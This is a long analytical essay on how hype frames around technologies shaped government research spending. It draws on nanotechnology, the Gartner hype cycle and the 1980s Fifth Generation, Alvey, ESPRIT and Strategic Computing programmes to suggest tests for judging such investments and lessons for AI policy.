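# How past technology hype frames steered public investment, and what AI policy can learn

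## What is a hype frame, and when has money spent under one aged well?

Governments often plan their spending on new technology around one large story about what is coming, as the United States did with nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. In January 2000 President Bill Clinton asked Congress to fund a National Nanotechnology Initiative, with a first request of nearly $500 million, up from $270 million the year before (White House, 2000). At the launch, Clinton's *Remarks at the California Institute of Technology in Pasadena, California* (2000) invited the audience to imagine the Library of Congress stored in a device the size of a sugar cube. Six days later, in his State of the Union address, Clinton (2000) told Congress that researchers would soon produce "molecular computers the size of a teardrop" with the power of the fastest supercomputers.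 Clinton kept the nanotechnology passage after speechwriters tried to cut it for length, according to an interview in Semiconductor Digest.

No teardrop computer followed, and most of the products that people now credit to nanotechnology are of other kinds. In Scientific American's *A Big Bet on Nanotechnology Has Paid Off*, Chad Mirkin, who directs a nanotechnology institute at Northwestern University, names quantum dots, tiny semiconductor crystals that produce the colours in some television screens. The National Academies' *Quadrennial Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative (2025)* adds COVID-19 vaccines, some of which are carried into the body's cells by nanoscale particles of fat. Clinton did mention medicine at the launch, including the detection of tumours only a few cells across, so the later successes were not a complete surprise. The programme looks like a waste of money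 if judged by the teardrop computer, but a good investment if judged by the vaccines, provided they would not have been developed without it.

### Hype, frames and commitments

Hype is a surge of attention and strong claims about a technology's future that runs ahead of the evidence. The claims may later prove true or false. Some scholars define the word more narrowly. The definition in *Technology hypes*, by Bareis, Roßmann and Bordignon, requires attention and confidence to rise and then decline. It also separates hype from a vision of the future by its urgency, since people who hype a technology press others to act at once and dwell on what latecomers will lose. The urgency matters a great deal for public spending. The decline is better left out of the definition, because otherwise every case of hype counts as a disappointment before anyone has looked at what happened.

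A hype frame is a named story about a coming technology that gives governments their view of what the problem is, why it is urgent and what to fund. *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology* (Rip and Voß, 2013) quotes an example in which the UK's research councils, which distribute public research money, explain why they will concentrate on nanoscience. They present the problem as how to win an economic prize, since the field could transform electronics, computing and optics, and Britain holds a tenth of the market. They present it as urgent because products that incorporate nanotechnology are due to add $1 trillion to the world economy by 2015. They propose to fund a series of research programmes that run from basic science to application. The councils introduce the trillion with "It is estimated" and name no source.

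An umbrella term is a broad label, such as "nano" or "smart", that lets many different projects claim the same funds. According to Rip and Voß, such a term starts as a fragile proposal to group several lines of research and tie them to a public concern, and it becomes established once funders build laboratories and grant schemes around it. Bareis and colleagues note that people use such prefixes to reach a wider audience even when they know there is little shared understanding of what the word means. This breadth helps a government that cannot foresee which line of research will succeed, since research on screens and research on drug delivery could both qualify as nanotechnology. It also makes the results hard to add up, because almost any advance in chemistry or materials can later be counted as nanotechnology.

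Frames can also persist after projects fail. Rip and Voß cite Kornelia Konrad's research on the information superhighway, the early-1990s name for a national network that would carry interactive services to every home. When projects under that name failed, government agencies and city governments blamed particular circumstances and paid for further projects without reconsidering the promise. A string of failed pilots is therefore weak evidence that officials have stopped believing in a frame.

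It helps to judge what governments buy separately from the story that led them to buy it. A commitment is anything a government binds itself to under a frame, including grants, buildings, subsidies, standards, rules, training or a new agency. Some commitments produce general-purpose assets, such as trained people, shared laboratories and open standards, which stay useful even if the frame is wrong. Others produce frame-specific assets, such as a factory that can make only one kind of device, which are worth their cost only if the frame is right. Many purchases are a mixture. A cleanroom (a dust-free laboratory for making very small structures) can serve both chip engineers and biologists, but one of its machines may suit only the process that was fashionable when the university ordered it.

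### Is hype a fault?

Critics argue that hype misleads and that the public bears much of the harm. Bareis and colleagues list poor policy decisions, misdirected money, neglect of more pressing social consequences and damage to trust in science. They also report that scientists who readily reject certain visions among themselves still use them to win money or legitimacy from politicians. A newer group, working in what it calls Critical Hype Studies, puts more weight on power. In *Towards Mapping and Defining Critical Hype Studies*, Galanos, Belsunces Gonçalves and colleagues argue that hype shapes which futures people consider possible and fundable, and often narrows the alternatives. In Hendrix's (2026) interview, *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, Belsunces Gonçalves points out that only some people have the standing and platforms to create hype, and so to influence how public funders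 and regulators think. A finance ministry can apply this by asking who is promoting a technology and what they stand to gain.

In *After Hype* (2026), which calls for a field of Hype Studies, Pollock and Williams take what they call a symmetrical view. They don't assume in advance that hype is true or false, and instead trace what people do because of it. They reason that nobody can establish the prospects of a radically new technology before funding decisions are due, so people who need to act together need some shared story about the future. Brown and Michael made a similar point earlier in *A Sociology of Expectations*, arguing that promises give momentum to ventures whose practical value nobody has yet demonstrated. They add that failed expectations have severely damaged the credibility of whole professions and industries.

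The two camps are closer than they sound. Galanos and colleagues also deny that hype is mere exaggeration, and one of the critics whom Hendrix interviewed, the journalist Marché Arends, accepts that activists use hype to good ends. They disagree about how to treat a claim whose truth is still unknown. Critics want someone to challenge it before money is committed, but such a challenge usually rests on a rival forecast, which may be just as wrong. For looking back at old programmes, the symmetrical view seems the better starting point. The teardrop computer did not arrive, but that tells us little about whether funding the research in 2000 was reasonable. The critics are right, though, that public money always has other uses, so somebody eventually has to ask whether a commitment was worth its price.

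### Wrong in size, timing or form

A hype frame can be wrong in three ways. It can be wrong about size, when the effect is larger or smaller than predicted. The British forecast of a trillion is a likely example, but that depends on what is counted. A car with a nanoscale coating can be counted at the price of the whole car or of the coating alone, and the total easily reaches a trillion only if the whole car counts.

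A frame's timing is wrong when the effect comes earlier or later than predicted. In the same sentence as the teardrop-sized computer, Clinton said that devices able to translate foreign languages as fast as a person can talk would arrive "soon". Phone apps that did something similar took more than a decade to appear, and longer to work well.

A frame is wrong in form when the predicted effect arrives through a different technology. Phones gained the kind of computing power that only supercomputers had in 2000, but it came from conventional silicon chips, which manufacturers kept shrinking, not from molecular computers.

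The value of public spending under a hype frame depends partly on how the frame is wrong. If it misjudges the size of demand, the government has bought the right thing in the wrong quantity. If it expects demand too early, equipment ages and trained people move to other work before the demand comes. If it misjudges the form the technology will take, the outcome depends heavily on how much of the money went into general-purpose assets.

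Officials setting budgets cannot always tell a late technology from a mistaken one. At Caltech, Clinton also said that most people assumed new mothers would, within a few years, bring home a genetic map of their child. Twenty-five years later, most babies still go home without one, but sequencing has become cheap enough that the forecast may yet come true.

### How to tell whether a commitment aged well

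Three questions give a workable yardstick, and they apply to each commitment separately:

- Was the thing still in use after the label faded?
- Did it meet the goal that its sponsors stated at the time?
- Would it have been worth buying had the frame been false?

The question about use is about people because a building can remain after no one has a reason to enter it. The label has to have faded because, while the frame still attracts money, people may use a facility just to qualify for a grant. The question about goals guards against rewriting them later, since sponsors tend to remember the aims that worked out. The sugar cube, for example, rarely appears in later lists of achievements. The question about a false frame is hypothetical, so reasonable people will answer it differently. It is still worth asking because it is the only one of the three that an official can apply to a proposal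 before funding it.

Shared nanotechnology laboratories show how the test works. The National Academies committee found that thousands of researchers from universities and companies use them every year, many for work on semiconductors. The White House had planned for centres and networks from the start, so the laboratories also match a stated aim. They would probably have been a sensible purchase even without a nanotechnology revolution, because chemists, biologists and chip designers all need expensive microscopes that few departments can afford alone. The answer on use is provisional, since the initiative still exists in law and its label has not entirely disappeared.

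### What would have happened anyway?

A commitment can pass all three tests and still have changed very little. Nobody can directly observe the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the programme. The National Academies committee calls vaccines, home tests and other commercial products "a clear indication" of the initiative's benefits, but its summary does not compare them with a counterfactual. Researchers were already working on fat particles as drug carriers decades before 2000.

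Mirkin goes further than the committee on this point. He writes that electronics would have continued to shrink without the initiative, and he credits it with moving nanotechnology into medicine, chemistry, optics and transport. His institute represents more than $1 billion in research, teaching and infrastructure, so he is well informed but has a stake in the matter. His concession about electronics deserves more weight than his claim about medicine because it runs against his interest.

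Official completion rates compare what a project did with what its plan said it would do, so they do not show whether the money was well spent. If a city plans to install 1,000 air sensors and installs them all, its completion rate is 100 per cent whether or not engineers look at the data, and whether or not the city would have bought the same sensors out of its ordinary budget. The rate also leaves out what the money and the engineers would otherwise have done. Agencies usually write the plans they measure themselves against, and can choose targets they expect to hit.

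Better evidence comes from comparing firms that won a grant with similar firms that just missed one, or towns that joined a scheme early with towns that joined late. This requires records on those that missed out, which few programmes keep. Comparing countries is even harder when a frame spreads. The US National Science Foundation records that Japan and South Korea announced national nanotechnology programmes in 2001, and that the European Community, Germany, China and Taiwan followed in 2002. By 2005 about 80 countries had nanotechnology activities, partly inspired by the American programme. Few rich countries were left to compare against, and the American programme had changed what the others did. In most cases the best available estimate of the money's effect is a rough range, based on what was already under way before the money came and what happened in similar fields that had no fashionable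 label.

### Why these five cases

The evidence comes from five frames. Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s tried to build computers that reason with logic, and is the only early frame that was about artificial intelligence. The information superhighway followed in the 1990s, and nanotechnology from 2000. Industry 4.0 is the German name, from 2011, for factories in which machines exchange data over networks. Smart city programmes, mostly of the 2010s, put sensors and data systems into urban services. Governments used each name when they asked for money, which makes the spending easier to trace, and each frame is old enough for at least a partial judgement of whether its results stayed in use. What governments funded also varied, from a single research project to factory subsidies and street equipment.

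All five cases are famous, which biases the sample. They can show how money is spent well or badly under a frame, but not how often. Even if three of the five left something useful behind, the next frame would not necessarily have a 60 per cent chance of doing so. The bias probably runs in two directions. Frames that come true tend to stop being called hype, so people looking for examples find too many disappointments. But programmes that survive have the staff and budgets to commission their own histories, which are seldom harsh, while small schemes that quietly failed left few documents. Governments that heard one of these stories and declined to pay are also missing, so we can learn very little from these cases about the consequences of refusing.

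## How does a frame turn into a budget?

In each of the five cases, somebody had to turn a story about the future into a line in a public budget. The best-known account of how this happens is Harro van Lente's promise-requirement cycle. Promoters of a new technology make a broad promise. If funders and users accept it, they set requirements for what the technology must do, by when and at what cost. Researchers work towards those requirements. Depending on the results, the promoters strengthen, qualify or withdraw the promise, and the cycle begins again. Van Lente (1993) argued in *Promising technology* that promises become requirements at several connected levels, so a minister's promise about national industry can reach a laboratory as a target for one material.

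For public money, the moment when a promise is accepted matters most. A laboratory director can then no longer ignore the promise without passing up a grant scheme, and the minister who announced the scheme has to explain any failure to deliver. Few public programmes go through all the steps in order, and several steps often happen at once.

### Promise, allies, forecast, rival

The opening promise is usually broad and large. Geels and Smit, two innovation scholars quoted in Pollock and Williams (2010), *The business of expectations*, argue that promoters set initial promises high not out of ignorance but to attract sponsors, influence the agenda and gain a protected space where work can continue before it is proven. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, goes further and counts promises as part of research itself. If so, officials should expect to see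 few modest proposals, because these are less likely to reach a minister.

Allies join because each can read its own interest into the promise. Van Lente's maxim was that "by sketching a future, others will find reasons to participate". A chip maker could take nanotechnology to mean smaller transistors, a hospital researcher better drugs, and a trade ministry exports, without any of them having to persuade the others. Governments can also build such an alliance on purpose, which is how the management scholar Georg Reischauer interprets Industry 4.0.

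A headline forecast then gives the alliance one number to show a finance ministry, such as the trillion dollars that British research councils cited for nanotechnology. These numbers usually describe a whole market, not what a programme would add to it. If the forecast market is $1 trillion and the country's share is 10 per cent, $100 billion appears to be at stake. But if the programme would raise that share to 10.5 per cent, it would add only $5 billion in sales. The gain in national income would be smaller still, since sales include the cost of imported parts and of workers who would otherwise have had other jobs.

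Fear of falling behind a rival country makes funding seem urgent. American officials worried about Japanese computing in the 1980s, and dozens of governments worried about nanotechnology after the American announcement. A rival's programme can look like independent evidence that the technology is promising, even though the rival may have relied on the same forecast or reacted to another country's programme. Once several governments have funded programmes this way, each can cite the others' budgets, so the number of programmes is weak evidence about the technology.

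### The firms that sell forecasts

Many of the forecasts come from companies whose business is selling them. Pollock and Williams call such companies promissory organisations, intermediaries that routinely produce many claims about the future and help shape the markets they describe. Their main example is Gartner, an American firm that advises organisations on what information technology to buy. In a later book, *How Industry Analysts Shape the Digital Future*, they put the industry that Gartner leads at $6 billion and several hundred firms.

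Besides promoting new technology, these firms rank suppliers, often critically, and decide which products belong to which category. One of the researchers watched the effect of this for almost a year inside an English local council that was choosing software to manage its dealings with residents. The council favoured a young company that none of its staff had heard of before, so an IT manager asked Gartner for a rating. Neither the analyst who took the call nor his colleagues in the United States knew the company, and he wrote that the proposal was not necessarily in the council's best interests. The company replied that it had never approached analysts because they had no category for what it sold. Another Gartner analyst then met the company, was impressed, and advised the council not to read too much into its being unknown. By then the sceptics on the council's team had the argument they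 needed, and the council dropped the company.

Pollock and Williams regard this as a strong form of influence. The sequence of events supports them, though it is a single case and the team already had doubts. Nobody had shown that the product was bad, but the firm's categories determined which suppliers looked normal, and the council found it hard to defend spending public money on one that didn't.

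The same researchers watched a Gartner analyst review his own old slides before more than 200 people at an annual conference on information technology in universities. He asked the audience to vote by show of hands. One slide, from 1996, had predicted that distance learning would be a mainstream activity on 80 per cent of campuses by 2001. About ten years after he made the forecast, few people thought it had come true. He had also expected a new online institution, Western Governors University, to have a dramatic impact on higher education. The audience laughed at its name, and he replied that it had at least shaken universities up, then moved on. Western Governors has since become one of the largest universities in the United States by enrolment, so that forecast was wrong mainly in timing. Still, no university could have planned a budget around it, and the analyst lost little by making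 it. An official who builds a programme on a purchased forecast bears more of the risk than the firm that sold it.

### Graphene, 3D printing and the named programme

A name and a budget line turn general enthusiasm into something people can apply for. *The Future as Practice* (Alvial-Palavicino, 2015) traces this process for graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The European Commission had created a scheme called Flagships for large, science-driven projects with a "visionary goal". To bid for it, the graphene community drew up a roadmap of the material's most plausible future in science and products. Its organisers collected the expectations of researchers, companies and investors through a website and expert meetings. The roadmap gave each group a role and made that group's work look legitimate. In 2013 the Commission chose graphene as one of its first two Flagships, with a planned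 budget of about €1 billion over ten years.

So the people who described graphene's future were also applying for the money to bring it about. This was hardly improper, since few outsiders knew the material well enough to write a roadmap. But a roadmap written for a funding bid is a weak guide to what a disinterested panel would have predicted.

Consumer 3D printers, by contrast, began with hobbyists, who built and improved the machines in shared workshops before companies took them up. Alvial-Palavicino finds that people in this field dealt with the future in two ways. Those who thought in economic terms stressed urgency and competition, and spread high expectations through the media. Those in the open-source community shared designs, negotiated open standards and learned by experiment. The field still went through a hype, so having working machines in users' hands does not prevent hype,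 but it does give officials something to inspect besides a forecast. Alvial-Palavicino chose the two cases for their contrast and did not try to measure which route gave the public more for its money.

### Relabelling and the spending figures

Once a programme has a name and a budget, applicants adapt to it. Some relabel their existing work, describing it in the words of the current frame to win funding. A chemist who has studied small particles for fifteen years can present the same work as nanotechnology by changing the title of a proposal. This need not be dishonest, because the work may well fit the programme's definition. Other applicants also change their research plans, which is what the programme is meant to achieve. An outsider can't easily tell the two groups apart from a list of funded projects.

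Agencies also relabel existing research, which distorts the spending figures. Suppose a ministry announces a nanotechnology programme of €300 million a year. Of this, €120 million is existing grants for small-scale materials research, €60 million is moved from unrelated research, and €120 million is new money. Official nanotechnology spending rises from zero to €300 million, while actual spending on such work rises by €180 million and total research spending by €120 million. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things, and the minister will probably announce the largest. A rival government then compares that figure with its own spending and concludes that its country is falling behind.

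The distortion reverses when the label goes out of fashion. Researchers drop the word from their titles, agencies stop reporting the category, and a government can appear to have abandoned a field even though the same laboratories are doing much the same work.

Applying the new definition to earlier years is a partial remedy, because it keeps old work from showing up as growth. The White House must have done something like this in 2000, since it compared its first nanotechnology request with a figure for the year before, when the initiative did not yet exist. The total still depends on which work officials include, and they have reason to include more once a larger number looks like success.

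### When officials need the promise kept

Officials who run a programme acquire an interest in the promise behind it. Pollock and Williams doubt that people are held accountable in the same way for every promise. A long-range prediction may be so distant and scientifically uncertain that nobody answers for it, but people can check a short-range one. In a public programme, the long-range promise is typically about jobs or market share, and the short-range one is about issuing funding calls and spending the year's money on time. An official can keep the short-range promises for a whole career without learning whether the long-range one was true. This helps explain why failed superhighway projects led to further projects, and how the cycle can continue without much progress.

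The frame's breadth helped to build the coalition, but it also meant the allies never had to agree on what would count as success, so each can choose its own measure afterwards. If a programme supports forty lines of research, a few will probably do well, and its annual report can describe those. Nobody can judge whether the success rate was good unless somebody recorded all forty at the start, with what each was meant to achieve.

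Broad promises can also slow delivery. *Dual dynamics of promises and waiting games* (2012) examines two fields grouped under nanotechnology, large-area electronics made from organic materials and nanoscale drug delivery. It finds that open-ended promises are forceful in policy discussions but can hinder their own fulfilment. Companies hold back from concrete products because no customer has yet said what it wants, and they end up waiting for one another.

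Moore's law, the forecast that chips would keep gaining power at a steady rate, had the opposite effect. Van Lente attributes its success to companies acting on the prediction, which gave others reason to do the same. An industry association turned it into a regular forecast that machine and materials suppliers could plan around. Chip makers also already had paying customers and an improving technology, so a precise target would not have done as much for molecular computers. Still, the comparison suggests that a government can get more from a promise by quickly turning it into a few specific requirements, even if it loses some allies who liked the vaguer version.

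### Does the hype cycle exist?

If expectations rise and fall in a regular way, governments might be able to wait for the right moment to spend. Gartner introduced its hype cycle in 1995 and has since applied it to a great many technologies. The chart plots expectations against time. After an "innovation trigger", such as a striking demonstration, the line climbs steeply to a "peak of inflated expectations" and drops into a "trough of disillusionment". It then rises gently along a "slope of enlightenment" and levels off, below the peak, at a "plateau of productivity". Gartner advertises the charts with the words "Know what to invest in — and when" and describes them as a view of how a technology will evolve over time. Researchers can therefore test the curve as a forecast.

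Shi and Herniman (2023) point out in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution* that users of Gartner's hype cycle have taken its vertical axis to mean either expectations or visibility. These can move in opposite directions, as when a scandal makes a technology more visible but lowers expectations of it. Gartner's analysts place each technology on the chart by judgement, after debating client conversations, supplier briefings and market forecasts with colleagues, so outsiders can't recompute its position from published data.

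In 2016 Ozgur Dedehayir and Martin Steinert looked for the curve in Gartner's technology databases and found inconsistencies in the firm's reports. They proposed that researchers look for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within existing models of how technologies mature, without necessarily keeping Gartner's. Their result is stronger evidence than a general complaint that the chart is too simple, because the data came from the firm that promotes it.

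Some evidence does support hype cycles. Shi and Herniman describe a study by Alkemade and Suurs, who analysed several thousand public statements about biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008 and found signs of hype cycle dynamics in all three technologies they followed. But Shi and Herniman also note that most academic work has only tried to confirm that such cycles exist, using press coverage, patents or internet searches, and explains little about why they rise and fall. A burst of press coverage followed by a decline is easy to find for almost any news story. An investor would need to know whether and when the later recovery in Gartner's curve will happen.

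*Comparing technological hype cycles* (van Lente, Spitters and Peine, 2013) examines three hypes: telephone calls over the internet, gene therapy, and superconductors that work at less extreme cold than earlier ones. It concludes that the patterns "vary a lot" and that a field's ability to cope with disappointment depends on how expectations at different levels interact. In gene therapy, for example, a patient's death in an American trial in 1999 badly damaged confidence in the treatments then being tested, but the broader belief that doctors might one day correct faulty genes survived. American regulators approved the first gene therapy for an inherited disease in 2017. An official who had funded the field soon after the death, expecting a quick recovery, would have waited most of two decades.

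Alvial-Palavicino similarly describes hype as taking different shapes. The hype about high-temperature superconductors in the 1980s was short and sharp, while fuel cells and artificial intelligence went through several rounds of excitement and disappointment without losing all credibility. A fall after a peak may therefore lead to a plateau, another peak or very little.

A 2026 conference abstract, *Modeling Hype*, uses a computer simulation to test whether ordinary feedback could produce the curve. In the simulation, expectations follow a technology's performance, but media attention amplifies them. Adoption brings in money for further development, and the technology improves with experience, though more slowly as it nears a limit. In preliminary runs, expectations overshot, adoption slowed temporarily after performance disappointed, and a recovery followed as the technology improved. Unlike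 the case studies, the simulation shows that a hype cycle can appear without any of the participants lying or behaving foolishly. But the depth and timing of the trough depended strongly on how the media responded, how slowly people adjusted their expectations and how fast the technology improved. The simulation has not yet been calibrated against industry evidence.

### Can an official use the curve to time spending?

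The official probably can't use Gartner's curve to choose a year. They would need to know where a technology stands now, and a peak becomes recognisable only after the fall has begun. They would also need to know how long the trough will last, which in the simulation depends on quantities that nobody can measure in advance, including the rate of future improvement. And they would need some assurance that a recovery will come. Gartner's curve always includes one, but some real technologies never recover.

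The official's decision also changes the curve. A large public programme attracts press coverage, applicants and private money, so a government that spends at what it takes to be an early stage may be helping to create the peak. Investors who believe in the curve complicate things further by preparing to leave before the fall they expect. Gartner (2025) tells readers to keep up with emerging technologies "or risk falling behind", which works against its chart's warning about inflated expectations.

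When a government should spend also depends on what it is buying. A city buying finished software can often let others find the faults, so waiting until the excitement has passed is reasonable advice. For research and training, the plateau is too late to begin, because a doctoral student who starts now will be useful in four or five years. There is even a case for funding research in the trough, when private investors have left and public money is less likely to pay for work that would have happened anyway. But a promising field in a trough looks much like a field that is failing for good reasons, and only the technical evidence can distinguish them. A budget official is better off asking directly whether the technology is getting cheaper and more reliable, and whether people keep using it after the grant ends.

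## What did the race to build the Fifth Generation computer buy?

The earliest of the five frames dates from October 1981, when Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) presented a ten-year plan for a "fifth generation" of computers. Work began in April 1982 at a new institute, ICOT, where engineers on loan from eight electronics firms worked together. Earlier generations had differed in their components, from vacuum tubes to densely packed chips, but the fifth would differ in what it could do. According to Ray (1993), in *Government-Sponsored Collaborative Research to Promote Information Technology*, its planners wanted it to understand spoken instructions, reason as people do and explain how it had reached a conclusion. A planning paper that Gaines quotes in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing* promised to improve computers' intelligence "to match that of a human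 being".

### A bet on logic

In logic programming, a programmer gives the computer facts and rules instead of the steps to carry out, as most programmers do. The programmer then asks a question, and the computer searches for a chain of rules that answers it. Given that Anna is Ben's mother, Ben is Carl's father, and a parent's parent is a grandparent, it can work out that Anna is Carl's grandmother. Each use of a rule is one logical inference. A question may have many possible chains, so several processors can in principle explore them at the same time.

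MITI's planning committee, which met more than a hundred times between 1979 and 1981, put a logic language at the centre of the design. Engineers would build processors that carried out inferences directly, and programmers would write everything else in logic. The target was a prototype with 1,000 processors, running at 100 million to 1 billion inferences a second. These details come from an overview by Koichi Furukawa, a professor at Keio University, which Kahaner (1993) condenses in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*.

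The researchers started with Prolog, the best-known logic language, but found early on that it had no way to express tasks that run at the same time. They designed a replacement, which many outside specialists admired.

The hardware problem was harder to fix. Makers of general-purpose microprocessors sold to many kinds of customers, so they could afford to redesign their chips every few years. A specialised processor has to beat the general chips on sale when it is finished. If it starts with a fivefold speed advantage and general chips double in speed every two years, the advantage disappears in less than five years, about as long as a team might need to design the machine, build it and write software for it. Tick (1992) conceded in *ICOT Evaluation Report* that critics could accuse the institute of trying to "naively leapfrog" microprocessors that improved every year.

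More fundamentally, the project bet that rules would lead to machine intelligence. People have to write those rules, which is feasible for parts of the law but very difficult for recognising a voice. Ray quotes a 1992 article in the journal Nature, which argued that other approaches, including neural networks that learn from examples, had clearly looked more promising by the mid-1980s. But MITI had told the finance ministry that it would build a machine with 1,000 processors, and according to Nature it had no choice but to continue. The promise had become a requirement, as in van Lente's cycle, and nobody could revise it without losing face.

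The largest machines shown in 1992 had 256 processors. According to Feigenbaum, an American AI researcher, they reached the planned speed range, at about 150 million inferences a second. A two-year follow-on project then set out to move the software to ordinary computers.

### What the project cost

The government spent about ¥54 billion over eleven years. Furukawa's breakdown is ¥8 billion for the first three years, ¥22 billion for the next four, ¥21 billion for the three after that, and ¥3.6 billion for a final year the planners had not originally expected. MITI had also wanted the firms to match its money, but Ray reports that they never did and sent only researchers, at the government's expense.

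In June 1992 the New York Times reported that the project cost $400 million, in a story that Watkins reprints in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives $417 million. Both figures assume roughly 130 yen to the dollar, a rate from the end of the project. At the 1982 rate of about 250 yen, the same spending comes to less than $220 million. If the firms had matched the government's spending in full, the total at the later rate would be more than $800 million. Early press totals are a poor guide to what Japan paid because they depended on the exchange rate and on money from industry that never arrived.

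### Basic research or a bid for markets?

Foreign researchers who knew the project wrote evaluations of it in June 1992, and most were favourable. The *Evaluation Report* by Wolfgang Bibel, a German specialist in logic, judged it an outstanding success. The British computer scientist Treleaven, in his *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, credited the project with pushing Japanese firms to move resources into software. He also remarked that replacing "logic" with "neural networks" in the original plan would make it almost identical to the plan for Japan's next computing programme. He meant this as praise for a plan that had lasted, but it also suggests that little of the plan depended on logic, the technology on which the money was spent.

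Shapiro (1992), whose field was logic programming, agreed that the institute had reached its technical goals. But he wrote that its applications showed the approach was practical, not that it was better than the alternatives, and that its influence was limited because its software ran only on the project's own machines. He described the evaluation workshop as "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials present, in which one logic programmer after another urged them to keep the institute open. These evaluators understood the work, but many belonged to a field that stood to lose its largest funder. Shapiro's criticisms, like Tick's, therefore deserve more weight than the general praise.

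Feigenbaum, who had co-written a 1983 book warning Americans about the project, was less enthusiastic in his later assessment. He found that the applications never went beyond demonstrations and that the computer manufacturers became disenchanted. Ray adds that NEC, one of the eight firms, kept its logo off its equipment at the 1992 exhibition.

The strongest claim in the project's favour is that it trained a generation of computer scientists. This was the view of Tick, who had spent a year at the institute on an American grant. Engineers from rival firms worked together, published abroad and used electronic mail, which few Japanese corporate laboratories then offered. An unusual number earned doctorates, and several became professors. Tick called these opinions unsubstantiated, but they fit the other accounts. According to Ray, 184 researchers, all under 35, worked at the central institute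 in its first ten years. The New York Times wrote of hundreds, perhaps thousands, of trained engineers, presumably including those in the firms' own laboratories. The whole budget comes to nearly ¥300 million for each of the 184, so training at the institute cannot justify the cost unless the research was also worth a good deal.

Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, defend the project differently, arguing that its goal was never industrial competitiveness but basic research for the benefit of the international community. They conclude that it succeeded on those terms. Some evidence from the project's start supports them. Furukawa describes a discussion in 1979–81 about moving national projects away from catching up with foreign firms and towards contributing to world science. When Shapiro reread his 1982 report for the workshop, he found the same aims, along with a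 wish to raise Japan's prestige.

But "never" is too strong. Shapiro's 1982 report gave the project's ultimate goal as integrated hardware and software systems for the major computer applications of the following decade. MITI also expected companies to pay a large share, which would make little sense if the project were meant only as a gift to the world. The goals were mixed from the beginning, and the defence includes only the ones the project met.

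Nakamura and Shibuya later wrote a more guarded paper with the economist Odagiri. *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research* (Odagiri and colleagues, 1997) finds that the project spread knowledge, and that lending researchers to a temporary institute worked well in a country where few people changed employers. Odagiri and colleagues still doubt that the project should be a model for later ones. That assessment seems about right. The inference machines were specific to the project's frame, and few people had a reason to use one after it ended. The engineers took their skills to other companies and universities, where they could apply them to other work.

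### Britain's Alvey Programme

In 1981 foreign governments could see only the announcement and the record of MITI, the ministry behind it. From 1976 to 1980 MITI had put ¥30 billion into a joint project on chip technology, and by its end Japanese firms were among the world's leaders. An American scholar quoted by Ray thought the firms would probably have made the same advances later without the project, but few people abroad distinguished between speeding up the advances and making them possible.

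Britain, which had cut its AI research after the critical Lighthill report of 1973, first tried to join the Japanese project. The Japanese were interested mainly in British academic expertise, and the AI researcher Donald Michie reportedly compared working with them to "cooperating with a vacuum cleaner". A committee under John Alvey of British Telecom then proposed a national programme. In a Lords debate in January 1984, one speaker said that Japan's launch had "marked a new epoch" in information technology (Hansard, 1984). In *Policy-making in information technology*, Keliher (1987) asks why a government that advocated disengagement from the market agreed to fund the programme.

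The Alvey Programme ran for five years from 1983 with £350 million, of which the government paid £200 million and industry the rest. To make British industry more competitive, it supported about 200 joint projects between firms and universities in microelectronics, software and AI. Its planners intended it as the first half of a ten-year effort, but the government didn't fund the second half on anything like the same scale.

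The official evaluation, Guy and colleagues' *Evaluation of the Alvey programme for advanced information technology* (1991), found that the programme had met technical targets and built lasting links between industry and universities. It also found that British firms had lost market share while the programme ran, and that major firms had come wholly or partly under foreign ownership. In 1990 Fujitsu, one of the eight companies in Japan's institute, bought most of ICL, Britain's main computer manufacturer.

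Falling market share doesn't prove that the research was useless, since the share might have fallen further without Alvey. But Ray, who worked on the evaluation, gives a good reason why the programme could not have delivered what ministers wanted. Japan's successful joint projects had copied a known target, usually the latest IBM machine, and mostly gave each firm its own piece of the work. Alvey asked rivals to share knowledge in research far from the market. In this it resembled the Fifth Generation project, which had no results yet, more than the chip project that had made Japan's reputation.

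Drafting agreements on who would own the results delayed many Alvey projects, and a partner's withdrawal could disrupt the others. In *Look Back in Alvey*, Brian Oakley, who directed the programme, argued that supporting research is not enough to build a high-technology industry, but he credited Alvey with closer collaboration and a pool of skilled technologists. The Scientist's *Alvey Provides Model for Collaboration* adds that the programme drew leading scientists back to Britain.

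### ESPRIT in Europe

The European Community's programme, ESPRIT, had a budget of 1,500 million ECU for its first five-year phase, half of it from the Community, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1984). (The ECU was the accounting unit that preceded the euro.) CORDIS's *European programme (EEC) for research and development in information technologies (ESPRIT), 1984-1988* lists the programme's goals as giving European industry the basic technologies it would need in the 1990s, promoting cooperation between firms and preparing international standards. Treleaven, who attended the Tokyo launch in 1981, wrote that the Commission had set up ESPRIT in response to it. If so, the launch prompted the programme more than it shaped its content, since ESPRIT also covered chips, factory automation and office systems.

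By 1986 an independent review board had concluded that ESPRIT was well on the way to its objectives and moving faster than expected. The review came too early to show whether European firms would become more competitive. Ray, who is more sceptical, describes a programme driven by technology, with no formal way to connect projects to users' changing needs. He cites the OECD's finding that firms gained mainly in know-how and in the ambition of their research.

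ESPRIT's most durable result was collaboration across European borders. Treleaven's department at University College London came to work more closely with Philips, Siemens and Thomson than with any British company. The second phase had a budget of $2 billion, and The Scientist's *Esprit Funds 2nd Phase of Work* reports that it secured 200 projects and 3,000 researchers after a year of British opposition. Duarte traces the same line of funding to Horizon 2020, the European research programme that began in 2014. Funding that lasts three decades clearly has supporters, but its survival doesn't show how valuable the research was.

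In 1984 ICL, Bull of France and Siemens of Germany set up a joint research centre in Munich without government money. Ray reports that it had about 50 researchers, half as many as the Japanese institute, and that it could change direction when circumstances changed. It chose more modest projects and tied them to what the three companies needed.

### Strategic Computing in the United States

In October 1983, the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, published *Strategic Computing*, a plan that promised a new generation of "machine intelligence technology" for defence. This would include robotic vehicles for the Army, a computerised assistant for Air Force pilots and battle management software for the Navy. DARPA's managers wanted to advance chips, computer designs and AI software together and then combine them into working systems.

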